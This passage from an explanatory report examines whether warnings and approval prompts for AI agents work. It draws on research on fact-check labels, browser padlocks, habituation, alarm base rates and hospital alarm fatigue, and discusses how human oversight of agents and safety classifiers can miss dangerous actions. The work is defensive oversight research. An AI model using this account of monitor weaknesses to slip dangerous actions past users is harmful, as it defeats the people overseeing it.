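| Stamped "FALSE" | 16.1% |
| Unstamped, when other headlines had "FALSE" stamps | 36.2% |
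| Unstamped, when other headlines had "FALSE" or "TRUE" stamps | 26.9% |

The stamps nearly halved sharing of the headlines they marked, but made people more willing to share unstamped false headlines. When some true headlines also had a "TRUE" stamp, this side effect disappeared, and the share of people who thought fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines fell from 38.3% to 16.0%.

It was rational to trust unstamped headlines more. Each participant saw 16 true and 16 false headlines, and 12 of the false ones were stamped "FALSE". That left 16 true and four false headlines unstamped, so an unstamped headline had an 80% chance of being true, up from 50% with no stamps. If only 10% of the false headlines had been stamped, the chance would have been about 53%. The absence of a warning is therefore good evidence only when the checks catch most problems.

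A user who sees no alert from an agent faces the same uncertainty but usually doesn't know what share of attacks the software catches. That share also helps determine whether the warnings do more good than harm.

These were online experiments about hypothetical sharing, so the effect on real social media could be smaller or larger. Pennycook and colleagues also point out that the effect might shrink if people believed most headlines hadn't been checked.

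A more recent experiment, *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025), found something similar with labels on AI-generated images. In it, 1,354 people saw true and false claims paired with either AI-generated or human-made images. The labels reduced belief in false claims with AI-generated images. But they also made participants more likely to believe false claims with human-made images, and more hesitant to believe true claims with labeled images. People used the labels to judge whether a claim was true, although the labels showed only how an image was made.

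The British Psychological Society describes a later analysis of 21 studies with 14,133 adults, which found that warning labels can still slow the spread of misinformation, even among people who distrust fact-checkers. This finding is about labelled posts, so it is compatible with labels having a side effect on unlabelled ones.

### Why browsers removed their marks of approval

Apple removed the company name badge from Safari's address bar in 2018. Google moved the name from Chrome's address bar to the site information panel in 2019, with Chrome 77. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, said the change was mainly because the badge didn't protect people as intended. Users didn't seem to withhold passwords or card details when it was missing. The badge also took up space, sometimes displayed confusing company names, and conflicted with Google's plan to show secure connections in a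 neutral way. Chromium acknowledged that no single study had proved the badge completely ineffective or impossible to improve.

Google phased out the padlock more gradually. Chrome first removed the word "Secure" from beside it and began to mark pages without HTTPS as "Not secure". In September 2023, Chrome 117 replaced the padlock with a neutral settings icon, much like the one in von Zezschwitz and colleagues' survey. The three researchers, who worked at Google, had argued that a neutral icon would avoid showing a mark of approval when security was the normal state, and could guide people to more detailed information.

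Marking insecure pages makes sense when nearly every page is secure. A padlock that appears on almost all pages, including phishing pages, does little to distinguish them, whereas a "Not secure" label appears only on the exceptions. But the label is still a passive indicator, and many people may not notice it. Thompson and colleagues recommend warnings that interrupt users when a website's identity looks suspicious. They base this advice on the success of earlier full-page warnings, since their own experiments didn't test any.

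Some people still treat the absence of a warning as a good sign when the padlock is removed. In von Zezschwitz and colleagues' survey, 6% of people mentioned the lack of a warning when they explained how they had judged the shop.

Pennycook and colleagues solved this problem by adding a positive mark. This is consistent with what Google did, because the "TRUE" stamp showed what people cared about, whether the headline was true, while the padlock showed only something narrower about the connection. A green tick that shows only that an agent has finished its task would have the same problem as the padlock.

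## How quickly do people stop attending to a repeated warning?

People pay less attention to a warning the second time they see it, but large numbers of them stop obeying it only after many more repetitions. In one three-week experiment on people's own phones, the share of risky apps that people refused fell from 87% to 55% after about 70 warnings. When the warning's appearance kept changing, the share fell only to 76%. Participants saw about five warnings a day, whereas some coding agents ask for approval dozens of times a day.

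### How habituation works

Habituation is one of the simplest forms of learning and helps animals ignore things that don't matter. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) explains it with a theory from neuroscience. The first time someone sees a warning, their brain forms a mental model of it. The next time, they unconsciously compare the warning with the model, and if the two match, they rely on the model instead of looking closely.

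The model fades when the warning stops appearing, so the response partly recovers after a break. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* also reports that the response falls faster or further when repetitions come close together, but then recovers faster. The response also tends to fall faster after each round of repetition and recovery, which could be a problem for warnings in a tool that people use every working day.

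Habituation to one signal can generalize, or spread, to others that look like it. But Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti (2021) reviewed the evidence in *Context-Specific Habituation* and found that habituation can also be tied to a place or situation. Someone who no longer notices a prompt in one program might therefore still notice it in another.

### Other reasons for ignoring a warning

A user who clicks through a warning may have stopped noticing it, but they may also disbelieve it, be tired, or have decided the risk is worth taking. These explanations imply different ways to get the user to respond again.

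| Why the user ignores the warning | What should restore the response |
|---|---|
| Habituation | A new appearance, or a break from the warning |
| Disbelief | Evidence that the warnings are usually right |
| Fatigue | Rest; a new appearance shouldn't help much |
| Reasoned choice | Higher stakes, or an easier way to comply |

Researchers can check for fatigue by showing people something unfamiliar late in a session. People who respond to it as strongly as they would have at the start aren't just tired. It's harder to rule out that people have stopped believing the warning, because warnings that appear often are usually false alarms too. The cleanest test would be to show everyone the same number of warnings but vary how many were correct.

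Some evidence suggests that people make reasoned choices about warnings. Eargle (2017), in *Security Messages*, compared people who faced different penalties and concluded that users mostly weigh risks when a security message interrupts them. This fits the varied reasons that browser users gave Reeder and colleagues, though surveys can miss habituation.

### What brain scans show

In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues looked for habituation by scanning people's brains while they viewed repeated security warnings. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. Activity in the brain's visual processing areas dropped sharply after the second exposure and fell further after that. Ars Technica's *Spotted* (2015) describes a "large overall drop" after 13 exposures.

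Anderson and colleagues also designed a "polymorphic" warning, one that changes its appearance. People habituated to it less, both in the scanner and in a separate mouse-tracking experiment. Mouse movements are a rough measure of attention because people tend to move the mouse faster when they aren't reading closely. The same team's *From Warning to Wallpaper* (Anderson, Vance and colleagues, 2016) reports scans of 25 people and a mouse-tracking experiment with 80. Of the 12 variations the team tested, the four that held attention best were adding a symbol, turning the background red, making the warning jiggle, and making it zoom in.

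A later brain-scanning study suggests that the response to a repeated warning fades gradually rather than dropping sharply at the second exposure. Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020), in *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, showed 22 people 20 warnings and 20 ordinary software screens, six times each. Brain activity fell fairly steadily over all six repetitions. Some brain areas responded more to warnings than to ordinary screens, but the response to warnings faded in much the same way.

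Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, because Kirwan and colleagues mixed in 20 screens that each appeared only once. These screens produced more activity than the last showing of the repeated images in nearly every comparison. Activity also rose in areas linked to mind wandering, although people kept answering a simple question about more than 94% of the images.

Someone who recognizes a warning at a glance might need less visual processing and still make the safe choice, so these findings don't show that people stop obeying warnings after seeing them twice.

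### Five days in the scanner

Vance and colleagues then scanned 15 people aged 19 to 29 once a day for a five-day working week, tracking their eye movements at the same time. Each day, participants saw 40 warnings four times each, along with 100 images of ordinary software. Half of the warnings always looked the same, and the other half rotated through the four best variations. Each image stayed up for three seconds, and participants rated how severe its content was.

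People's eyes paused on an image an average of 9.1 times on the first day and 7.35 times on the fifth, a fall of 19%. More than half of that fall came by the second day. The total time their eyes rested on the image fell by only 11%, from 2.35 seconds to 2.08, so people were still looking at the warnings, but less thoroughly. They couldn't dismiss the warnings, and looking was part of their task, so attention might fall further in everyday use.

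People regained some of their lost attention overnight. Within each day, their eyes paused on the warning about 0.25 fewer times with each repetition, or roughly 0.76 fewer times between the first and fourth showings. By the next morning, the count had risen by 0.37, about half of the drop. Weak evidence suggested that this recovery shrank during the week.

Changing the warning's appearance slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The number of pauses fell about a third more slowly within a day and about a fifth more slowly across the week. Changing the appearance didn't improve overnight recovery.

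### Three weeks on people's own phones

The scanner experiment measured attention, so Vance and colleagues ran a field experiment to measure behavior. Every weekday for three weeks, they asked students to use their own Android phones to download and rank three little-known apps from an app store. The researchers had built the store, but the students believed it belonged to someone else.

Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told the students to reject any app whose list included charging their credit card, deleting their photos, recording audio at any time or selling their browsing data. The students had to pass a quiz on these rules, and the researchers warned that they could lose their course credit for reviewing too many dangerous apps.

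Of the 134 students who started, 102 took part for long enough to be included. They saw 7,248 permission warnings, an average of 4.74 each per weekday, and 2,695 of these contained a forbidden permission. The store always showed one group the same design. For the other group, it used 16 designs, half of them animated, and introduced a new set of four every four days.

| | Standard warning | Changing warning |
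|---|---|---|
| Participants | 55 | 47 |
| Risky apps refused at the start | 87% | 87% |
| Risky apps refused after three weeks | 55% | 76% |

Refusals fell by 32 percentage points with the standard warning and by 11 with the changing one, so changing the appearance prevented about two-thirds of the decline. The 21-point difference at the end is statistically significant but imprecise. The reported test result implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 36 points. Even with the changing warning, the share of risky apps that people accepted rose from 13% to 24%.

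The students still knew which permissions were dangerous. In a survey at the end, they rated their concern about the forbidden permissions at 6.03 out of 7 on average, compared with 1.97 for the safe ones.

But nothing bad happened to anyone who installed a risky app, so the students may have learned that the danger wasn't real. Vance and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but point out that it applied equally to both groups, and the group with the changing warning kept refusing far more often. This is a good argument that habituation caused much of the decline with the standard warning. Disbelief could still explain some or all of the 11-point fall with the changing warning.

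Both groups refused 87% of risky apps at the start. Some of the changing designs were more eye-catching, but if that had made them more persuasive, we would expect the group that saw them to have started with a higher refusal rate.

### Would a changing warning survive dozens of prompts a day?

The benefit lasted for the whole three weeks, but each person saw only about 71 warnings in that time. A developer who approves 50 actions a day would see that many in a day and a half.

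Vance and colleagues' statistical model gives a rough idea of what might happen next. If *n* is the number of warnings a person has already seen, and we leave out recovery after a break:

Standard warning: log odds of refusing = 2.082 − 0.027*n*

Changing warning: log odds of refusing = 2.320 − 0.012*n*

The log odds are the logarithm of the chance of refusing divided by the chance of accepting, so they are zero when both chances are 50%. For the standard warning, the chance of refusing falls from about 89% at the start to about 82% after 20 warnings, 68% after 50 and 50% after about 77. For the changing warning, it reaches 50% after about 193.

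At 50 prompts a day, that would be a day and a half for the standard warning and about four days for the changing one. The four-day estimate is very uncertain. It corresponds to 193 warnings, but the margin of error on how much the changing design slows the decline means the number could be anywhere from about 110 to 1,000. The model also doesn't account for how close together the warnings come. If closely spaced repetitions speed up habituation, both declines would be faster.

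The supply of new designs is another problem. In the field experiment, each person saw each of the 16 designs only four or five times. At 50 prompts a day, people would see each design that often in the first day and a half, and new designs would then be needed.

Breaks from the prompts probably wouldn't help much either. In the field experiment, the odds of refusing a risky app were about 2.2 times as high after a break of a day or more, though the evidence was borderline. Someone who sees five prompts a day gets that benefit on a meaningful share of them, but someone who sees 50 might get it only on the first few each morning.

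Changing a warning's appearance therefore looks more useful when the warning is already fairly rare. For an agent that asks about every command, the experiment suggests the change would delay habituation by only days.

### Ordinary notifications can wear down a warning too

People may also become habituated to a security warning they have never seen before, if it looks like messages they routinely dismiss. In *The Fog of Warnings* (2019), Vance, Eargle and colleagues tested this online by asking 600 people to sort pictures of Batman into cartoons and photographs. After each picture, a notification reported the person's score, and they had to click "continue".

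Each participant also saw one final message in place of a score notification, either after the first picture, before any notifications, or after the fifteenth, when they had dismissed 14. For most participants, it was one of four imitation Firefox security messages. The clickthrough rates in this table are calculated from the published odds, and each is based on about 60 people.

| Security message | Resemblance to the notification | Clickthrough with no earlier notifications | Clickthrough after 14 notifications |
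|---|---|---|---|
| Share your location | Very close | 25% | 46% |
| Install a browser add-on | Close | 25% | 39% |
| Open a spreadsheet containing macros | Slight | 13% | 8% |
| Save a program file | Slight | 3% | 3% |

Dismissing 14 harmless notifications nearly doubled clickthrough on the message that looked most like them. Clickthrough also rose for the add-on message, but that increase could be due to chance. There was no sign of an increase for the two messages that looked different.

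To check for fatigue, Vance and colleagues showed some people a picture of a yellow duck instead of a security message. People responded to the duck about as slowly after 14 notifications as they did at the start, whereas response times for the location message fell from about 4.2 seconds to 3.1.

This experiment doesn't prove that a different appearance keeps people attending to a warning, because the four messages also asked for different things. Hardly anyone agreed to save an unexpected program file even at the start, and that message may have stayed effective because the request was alarming or made no sense during a picture-sorting task. Vance and colleagues also say the notifications didn't affect response times to it, but their figures show that people responded about half a second faster, a statistically significant change. Some loss of attention may therefore spread even to messages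 that look quite different.

A follow-up with the same main title, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), used two field experiments and one fMRI experiment and again found that habituation spread from notifications to security warnings. Making the warnings look different from notifications, or having people respond to them differently, reduced the spread. Habituation may spread even when people can consciously tell a warning from a notification.

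An agent's approval prompt for a dangerous request may differ from one for a harmless request only in its text. This could be part of why Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session.

People are bad at noticing when a dialog they have seen repeatedly changes. Vance and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues in which people dismissed the same dialog repeatedly before its text changed. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. In a second experiment, showing the dialog more often cut the share who noticed immediately by about two-thirds.

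## How accurate must an indicator be before it helps?

Whether an indicator helps depends on its accuracy, how rare danger is, and what users do when it shows no alert, so no single accuracy figure is enough. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, and a detector catches 90% of dangerous actions and wrongly flags only 1% of safe ones, about 99% of its alerts will be wrong. In experiments, people ignored many alerts even when the alerts were right much more often than that. An indicator can even make people catch fewer dangers than they would without it, if they ignore its alerts and relax when it shows none.

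### Why most alerts are wrong when danger is rare

Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that point to a real problem. It depends on three numbers: the share of actions that are dangerous (the base rate, *p*), the share of dangerous actions that trigger an alert (the hit rate, *h*), and the share of safe actions that trigger one (the false-alarm rate, *f*). Out of all actions, a share *hp* is dangerous and triggers an alert, while a share *f*(1 − *p*) is safe and triggers one anyway. Therefore:

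positive predictive value = *hp* / (*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions and 10 of them are dangerous. A detector with a 90% hit rate catches 9 of the 10. With a 1% false-alarm rate, it also flags about 1,000 of the 99,990 safe actions. Only 9 of its roughly 1,009 alerts are real, or about one in 112. A user whose agent took 100 actions a day would see about one alert a day and a real one about every 16 weeks.

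An action that triggers one of these alerts is about 90 times as likely to be dangerous as the average action. But dangerous actions are so rare that any given alert is still almost certainly wrong.

If the detector caught all 10 dangerous actions, the positive predictive value would rise only to 1.0%. Halving the false-alarm rate instead would roughly double it, to 1.8%. For half of the alerts to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about 9 of the 99,990 safe actions, a false-alarm rate of 0.009%.

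Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the clearly dangerous commands in one test and 0.4% of ordinary actions in another. If both rates held and one action in 10,000 were dangerous, about 2% of its blocks would be correct. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, about 18% would be. Nobody has published how often agents' actions are actually dangerous.

The same detector's alerts are correct far more often in a test that contains many dangerous actions. If half of the actions are dangerous, as in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, a detector that catches 90% of dangerous actions and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones is correct in 99% of its alerts. People in such a test would have good reason to trust the detector, even though nearly all of its alerts would be wrong in everyday use.

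### How people respond to alerts that are often wrong

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, measured how the cry-wolf effect depends on accuracy. They had 138 students do a demanding task that required quick physical responses while alarms went off. Either 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' accuracy, so they responded to roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The other 10% responded to nearly all of the alarms or nearly none.

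Responding to alarms at the same rate that they are true, which psychologists call probability matching, is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 25% of alarms are true and a person responds to a random 25% of them, they will be right 62.5% of the time (0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75). Ignoring every alarm would be right 75% of the time, and responding to every alarm would at least catch every danger they correctly flag.

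*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) describes four experiments in a simulated chemical plant. Participants ordered supplies and also decided whether to rework containers of the finished product. An alarm system showed a red light for a suspected fault and a green one otherwise. To separate the detector's quality from the base rate, the researchers kept its hit rate at 80% and its false-alarm rate at 40%, and changed only how many containers were faulty. This made the positive predictive value 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%.

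In the first experiment, 56 students had no way to check whether an alarm was true. By the second half, those with the 10% system responded to about 16% of alarms, while those with the 70% and 90% systems responded to almost all of them. The detector performed equally well in every group.

The averages looked much like probability matching, but individuals varied widely. Of the 35 people whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, 16 responded to some and ignored others, and three responded to nearly all. An average response rate can therefore hide a large group of users whom the alerts barely protect.

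Manzey and colleagues point out that ignoring alarms with a low positive predictive value was rational in this experiment. Participants gained two points for a right decision and lost two for a wrong one, whether they had missed a fault or reworked a good container. With agents, a missed danger can do far more harm than a wasted check. If only one in 112 alerts is right, and checking an alert takes a minute and always reveals the truth, a user spends 112 minutes on checks for each danger found. That is worth the time if the danger is a deleted database, but not if it is a badly worded email.

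Letting people check the alarms almost eliminated the cry-wolf effect. In the second experiment, 80 students could open a picture that always showed whether a container was faulty, and each check took about eight seconds. Even when 90% of alarms were false, the students checked most of them, and nobody ignored more than 90% of alarms. Participants made the right decision after 98% of alarms when 10% of alarms were correct, but after 82% when 70% were correct, because they more often obeyed the more accurate alarms without checking.

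The checks took time away from the other task. In the three groups with the least accurate alarms, participants completed an average of about 61 supply orders, compared with 75 in the first experiment. People checked only slightly less when each check took about 14 seconds, nearly twice as long as before. Adding a third task reduced checking more. The group with the 10% system then ignored most of the alarms, and three of its 12 members ignored more than 90% of them.

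These results are encouraging for agents whose alerts users can check in a few seconds, but they should be applied with caution. Even the least accurate alarm in these experiments was right 10% of the time, about 11 times as often as the illustrative detector. The picture was also always correct, whereas an agent's user might have to search an inbox or read a program, and might still not find the problem.

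### Would a traffic light be better?

An indicator with three colors can show how likely danger is, instead of treating every alert alike. Suppose the designers of the illustrative detector keep the original threshold for an alert but add a stricter one. Actions that pass the stricter threshold get a red light, those that pass only the original get yellow, and the rest get green. The results might be:

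| Color | Dangerous actions | Safe actions | Chance that the action is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| Yellow | 4 | 995 | 0.4%, or one in 250 |
| Green | 1 | 98,990 | 0.001%, or one in about 99,000 |

The detector is no more accurate than before. Red and yellow together still flag nine dangerous actions and 1,000 safe ones. But users now have good reason to take red seriously, because half of the red lights mark dangerous actions and only ten appear in 100,000 actions.

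A green light means that danger is very unlikely but not impossible, since one dangerous action got through. How much reassurance it should give depends on the hit rate. If the detector caught only 20% of dangerous actions, eight of the ten would get a green light, and the chance that a green action was dangerous would be about one in 12,000, barely lower than the one in 10,000 for all actions. An attacker who could test attacks against the detector would also choose ones that got a green light.

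The yellow lights are the problem, because they make up 99% of the red and yellow lights and 249 out of 250 of them are false alarms. Checking them all is almost as much work as with the original alert, but ignoring them all lets through four of the ten dangerous actions, in addition to the one with a green light. "Yellow" or "caution" also gives users little idea of how likely danger is. They could reasonably take it to mean a one-in-three chance, when the true chance is one in 250.

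Even so, the traffic light could help a lot if people respond in proportion to accuracy. Under perfect probability matching, users would act on only 0.9% of the single alerts, and with a detector that has a 90% hit rate, they would stop less than 1% of the dangerous actions. With the traffic light, they would act on half of the red lights and 0.4% of the yellow ones, and would stop about 25% of the dangerous actions. Nearly all of the improvement would come from the red lights. These estimates are rough because they apply the matching rule far below the accuracy that Bliss and colleagues tested.

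Experiments on graded alarms, which show how likely a problem is, support the general pattern. In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz asked people to do a tracking task while monitoring four numbers for signs of a problem, with help from an automated alarm. The researchers found that graded alarms could improve how people divided their attention without necessarily requiring more of it. But they tested only four people, and the graded alarm was better than a simple one only when the workload was high.

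Manzey and colleagues also suggest graded alarms for situations where people can't check the facts. Two of the team ran a larger experiment with 60 people in the same simulated plant. Half had an ordinary alarm with red and green lights. The other half also had a yellow light, with the message that a container's molecular weight was "possibly too high". Both systems flagged 68 of 100 containers, but the graded one showed red for only 16 of them and yellow for the other 52. Of the 16 red alarms, 14 were true.

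| | Ordinary alarm | Graded: red | Graded: yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acted on it, when checking was impossible | 67% | 99% | 31% |
| Checked it, when checking was possible | 92% | 37% | 92% |
| Acted on it without checking, when checking was possible | 1% | 63% | 1% |

People with the graded alarm made fewer wrong decisions when checking was impossible, but accuracy was about the same with both systems when checking was possible. In both cases, people with the graded alarm did better at ordering supplies, apparently because they spent less time on alarms.

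The cry-wolf effect still occurred, but with the yellow light rather than the alarm as a whole. People ignored the yellow light more than two-thirds of the time when they couldn't check. Yellow lights on an agent would be wrong far more often than the ones in this experiment, so users would presumably ignore them even more often.

### Acting on alerts and relaxing without them

Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes two ways people respond to an indicator, compliance and reliance. Compliance means acting on an alert, such as stopping an agent because a red light appears. Reliance means taking no precautions as long as there is no alert, such as answering email while the light stays green.

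In theory, false alarms should reduce compliance by making users trust alerts less, while misses should reduce reliance by making them trust silence less. A user whose detector often raises false alarms but never misses anything would then double-check its alerts but still relax when it is silent.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people's compliance and reliance are independent. They had 32 students use a joystick to track a moving target while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge for readings outside a safe range. One group had no alarm, another had a perfect one, and the other two had alarms that were right in only 60% of the 80 trials. All 32 errors were false alarms in one of these two groups and misses in the other. The researchers told participants which kind of error to expect.

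| Alarm | Ability to tell failures from safe readings | Average time to report a failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.82 seconds |
| Perfect | 3.20 | 0.42 seconds |
| Errors were all misses | 2.61 | 0.88 seconds |
| Errors were all false alarms | 2.04 | 1.91 seconds |

The first column of results gives d′, a standard measure on which zero means guessing and a higher score is better. People with the false-alarm system did significantly worse than people with no alarm. They still reported 93% of the real failures, but they also reported a failure after 35% of the false alarms. The group whose alarm missed failures didn't differ significantly from the group without an alarm.

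Misses affected only reliance, as the theory predicts. People whose alarm missed some failures responded to it as quickly as those with the perfect alarm. They kept watching the gauge while the alarm was silent, and caught about 95% of the failures it missed.

False alarms damaged both. In this group, silence always meant that the gauge was safe, so participants could have ignored the gauge and concentrated on the joystick until an alarm sounded. But they tracked the target less accurately than people with the perfect alarm, even in trials where nothing went wrong and no alarm sounded. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms may lower trust in the whole system because they are so noticeable, or that the frequent sounds were distracting.

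Manzey and colleagues found no such spillover. Almost everyone in their first experiment relied on the green light as long as it was rarely wrong, no matter how many false alarms the red light gave. Their alarms were silent lights, while Dixon and colleagues used a spoken alert, so distraction could explain the different results. But the two experiments differed in many other ways, and neither was designed to compare lights with sounds.

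Workload also affected reliance in Manzey and colleagues' experiments. When 7% of green lights were wrong, people with two tasks checked about 40% of the green lights, but people with three tasks checked only about 9%. When 28% were wrong, people with three tasks still checked only about 30%. People often use agents so that they can do other things, so they may trust the absence of a warning more than the detector's accuracy justifies.

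### Is 70% reliability enough?

Wickens and Dixon (2007) appear to answer directly how accurate an aid must be before it helps. They collected 35 comparisons from 16 studies of people doing a task with and without an imperfect automated aid. They scored each comparison positive if the aid significantly improved performance, negative if it significantly worsened it, and zero otherwise. Then they fitted a line relating these scores to the aid's reliability. The line crossed zero at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%, so aids below about 70% were more likely to do harm than good.

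Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, redid this analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration. They wanted to know whether software that predicts when aircraft will fly too close together was accurate enough to show to more air traffic controllers. They dropped seven of the original studies, mostly for lack of a suitable comparison with unaided performance, and added three others. They also measured the size of each effect, not just whether it was statistically significant.

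Rein and colleagues' line crossed zero at 65%, close to the original figure, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%. Only 2 of the 12 studies found that an aid made performance worse. Both came from the same research group and used very similar tasks, and one was the experiment by Dixon and colleagues. Without those two studies, Rein and colleagues couldn't have estimated a crossing point. They also found no reliable relationship between positive predictive value and how much an aid helped, but they could easily have missed one because the studies varied so much.

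For agents, the definition of reliability is a bigger problem than the uncertainty. Both analyses define it as the share of all cases that the aid gets right:

reliability = (hits + correct silences) / all cases

When dangerous actions are rare, this figure depends mostly on how often the detector correctly raises no alert. The illustrative detector raises no alert for 98,990 safe actions and catches nine dangerous ones, so its reliability is 99.0%, far above the threshold, even though 99% of its alerts are wrong. A detector that never raised an alert would have a higher reliability, 99.99%.

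Rein and colleagues had the same difficulty with the aircraft software. Its accuracy was above every plausible threshold when they counted many pairs of aircraft that were never in danger, and below every plausible threshold when they left those pairs out. The 70% figure may be a useful rule of thumb for tasks like those in the original studies, where problems were common, but we can't use it to judge whether an alert about rare attacks on an agent will help.

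### When an indicator does more harm than good

A better test is to compare how many dangers people catch with and without the indicator. Let *b*0 be the chance that a user catches a dangerous action with no indicator. With an indicator, the detector flags a share *h* of dangerous actions, and the user acts on the alert with probability *a*. For the remaining share, 1 − *h*, the indicator stays silent, and the user catches the danger unaided with probability *b*1. The indicator reduces the number of dangers caught if:

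*ha* + (1 − *h*)*b*1 < *b*0

For example, if *b*0 is 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused, users without an indicator would catch 136 of 1,000 dangerous actions. If a detector flags half of those actions, users act on 20% of its alerts, and they catch only 2% of dangers when it gives no alert, they would catch 100 of the 500 flagged actions and 10 of the 500 missed ones, for a total of 110, or 11%. In this case, 26 more dangerous actions would get through with the indicator than without it.

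The detector in this example isn't useless, because users act on its alerts ten times as often as they catch a danger during silence. It does harm because they act on too few alerts to make up for the care they no longer take. Rearranging the formula gives the smallest value of *a* at which the indicator breaks even:

*a* = (*b*0 − (1 − *h*)*b*1) / *h*

| Share of dangers the detector catches | Share of alerts on real dangers that users must act on |
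|---|---|
| 20% | 60% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 15% |

These figures keep *b*0 at 13.6% and *b*1 at 2%. A strong detector can help even if users ignore most of its alerts, but users must be very attentive for a weak one to help. Even a strong detector could fail if it raises many false alarms. In the illustration, only 0.9% of alerts are correct. If users responded to alerts at that same rate, they would catch only about 1% of dangers, far fewer than without the indicator.

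However, people heeded Chrome's redesigned certificate warning 62% of the time. If they acted on these alerts as often, the detector that catches half of the dangers would raise the total caught from 13.6% to 32%.

The least certain number is *b*1, because nobody has measured how much less carefully people watch an agent when an indicator is silent. Research on breast cancer screening shows that such an effect is possible. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) discusses software that marks suspicious areas on X-rays to stop specialists from overlooking cancers. A specialist looks at the marks and decides whether to call the patient back for more tests. The software reduced errors by some specialists on some cases but increased errors by others, including on cases where its marks were correct.

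Alberdi and colleagues found these effects even among people who said they distrusted the software, which suggests that complacency isn't the only cause. They describe several other ways an alert can cause someone to miss a problem. People may search less thoroughly where there is no mark, which is reasonable if unmarked areas rarely contain anything. They may also start to require stronger evidence before acting on something unmarked. And if a correct mark is surrounded by obviously false ones, they may dismiss them all.

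*b*1 can be low even if the indicator's silence hasn't made people careless, because the dangers that a detector misses may also be harder for people to see. This was probably true of the commands that Anthropic's classifier missed. To measure the effect of silence, researchers would have to compare how often people catch the same missed dangers with and without the indicator.

The condition for net harm also leaves out the burden of false alarms. An indicator could pass this test and still take up so much of users' time that they turn it off.

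## What does hospital alarm fatigue show?

Hospital research shows that staff often respond slowly, or not at all, to alarms that rarely matter. It is less clear whether useless alarms make staff worse at responding to important ones. In one study of nurses in a children's hospital, response times doubled or tripled as useless alarms accumulated. In a larger study at the same hospital, recent useless alarms made no difference to response times, and nurses took less than a minute on average to respond when a child needed help. Hospitals could greatly reduce the number of alarms, but there is little evidence that staff then respond better.

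### What a bedside monitor does

A bedside monitor continuously measures a patient's heart rhythm, blood pressure, breathing and blood oxygen. It sounds an alarm or displays a message when a measurement stays outside set limits for a few seconds, or when its software detects an abnormal heart rhythm.

Some alarms are false. When a patient brushes their teeth, for example, the software can misclassify the movement as a dangerous heart rhythm. Other alarms are true but need no action, such as one for a brief dip in oxygen that corrects itself. Researchers call an alarm nonactionable if nobody needs to do anything about it, whether it is true or false. Most of an agent's approval prompts are also accurate but unnecessary.

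For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm for 461 adults in five intensive care units over 31 days. Most of the 2,558,760 alarms were silent messages, but 381,560 were audible. That is 187 audible alarms per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and found that 88.8% were false, a positive predictive value of about 11%. One patient produced 45% of these alarms, but even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms would still have been false.

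Many false alarms happened because the software didn't use all the available information. The sensors gave seven views, called leads, of each heartbeat. In 91% of the false alarms for a stopped heart, a heartbeat was visible in at least one lead. Poor signal quality was a factor in only about 9% of false alarms.

Unsuitable settings added many more alarms. One patient had a persistently irregular heartbeat and an average heart rate of 130 to 135, but the monitor's upper alarm limit stayed at 130. The monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days.

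Even when an alarm was true, the patient rarely needed treatment. Drew and colleagues examined 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially deadly rhythm, after leaving out a patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Only 12 episodes lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment. All 12 were life-threatening, so switching this alarm off would have been dangerous even though most of its alerts were unnecessary.

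In *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues (2025) cited earlier studies in which fewer than 23% of intensive care alarms were actionable. Their own definition counts an alarm as actionable only if staff treat the patient within a certain time of the alarm. Looking in on the patient doesn't count, so some nonactionable alarms may still have been worth checking.

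### Do useless alarms slow nurses down?

Alarm fatigue usually means that staff become less responsive after hearing too many alarms. Drew and colleagues describe a widely publicized 2010 case in which a patient died after several alarms for a low heart rate. Nobody working on the unit remembered hearing them, and government investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed. This is a single case, so it can't show how often alarm fatigue contributes to deaths.

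Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 children, half in intensive care and half on a general ward. Only 12.9% of alarms about the patient's condition were actionable in intensive care, and 1.0% on the ward.

The researchers studied potentially critical alarms that sounded when no staff were in the room. They timed how long the nurse took to enter or look through a window or door, and counted the patient's nonactionable alarms over the previous two hours. The modeled times in this table are statistical estimates, and the last two columns show what was observed on the ward.

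| Nonactionable alarms in previous two hours | Intensive care, modeled response | Ward, modeled response | Ward, half of alarms answered within | Ward, three-quarters answered within |
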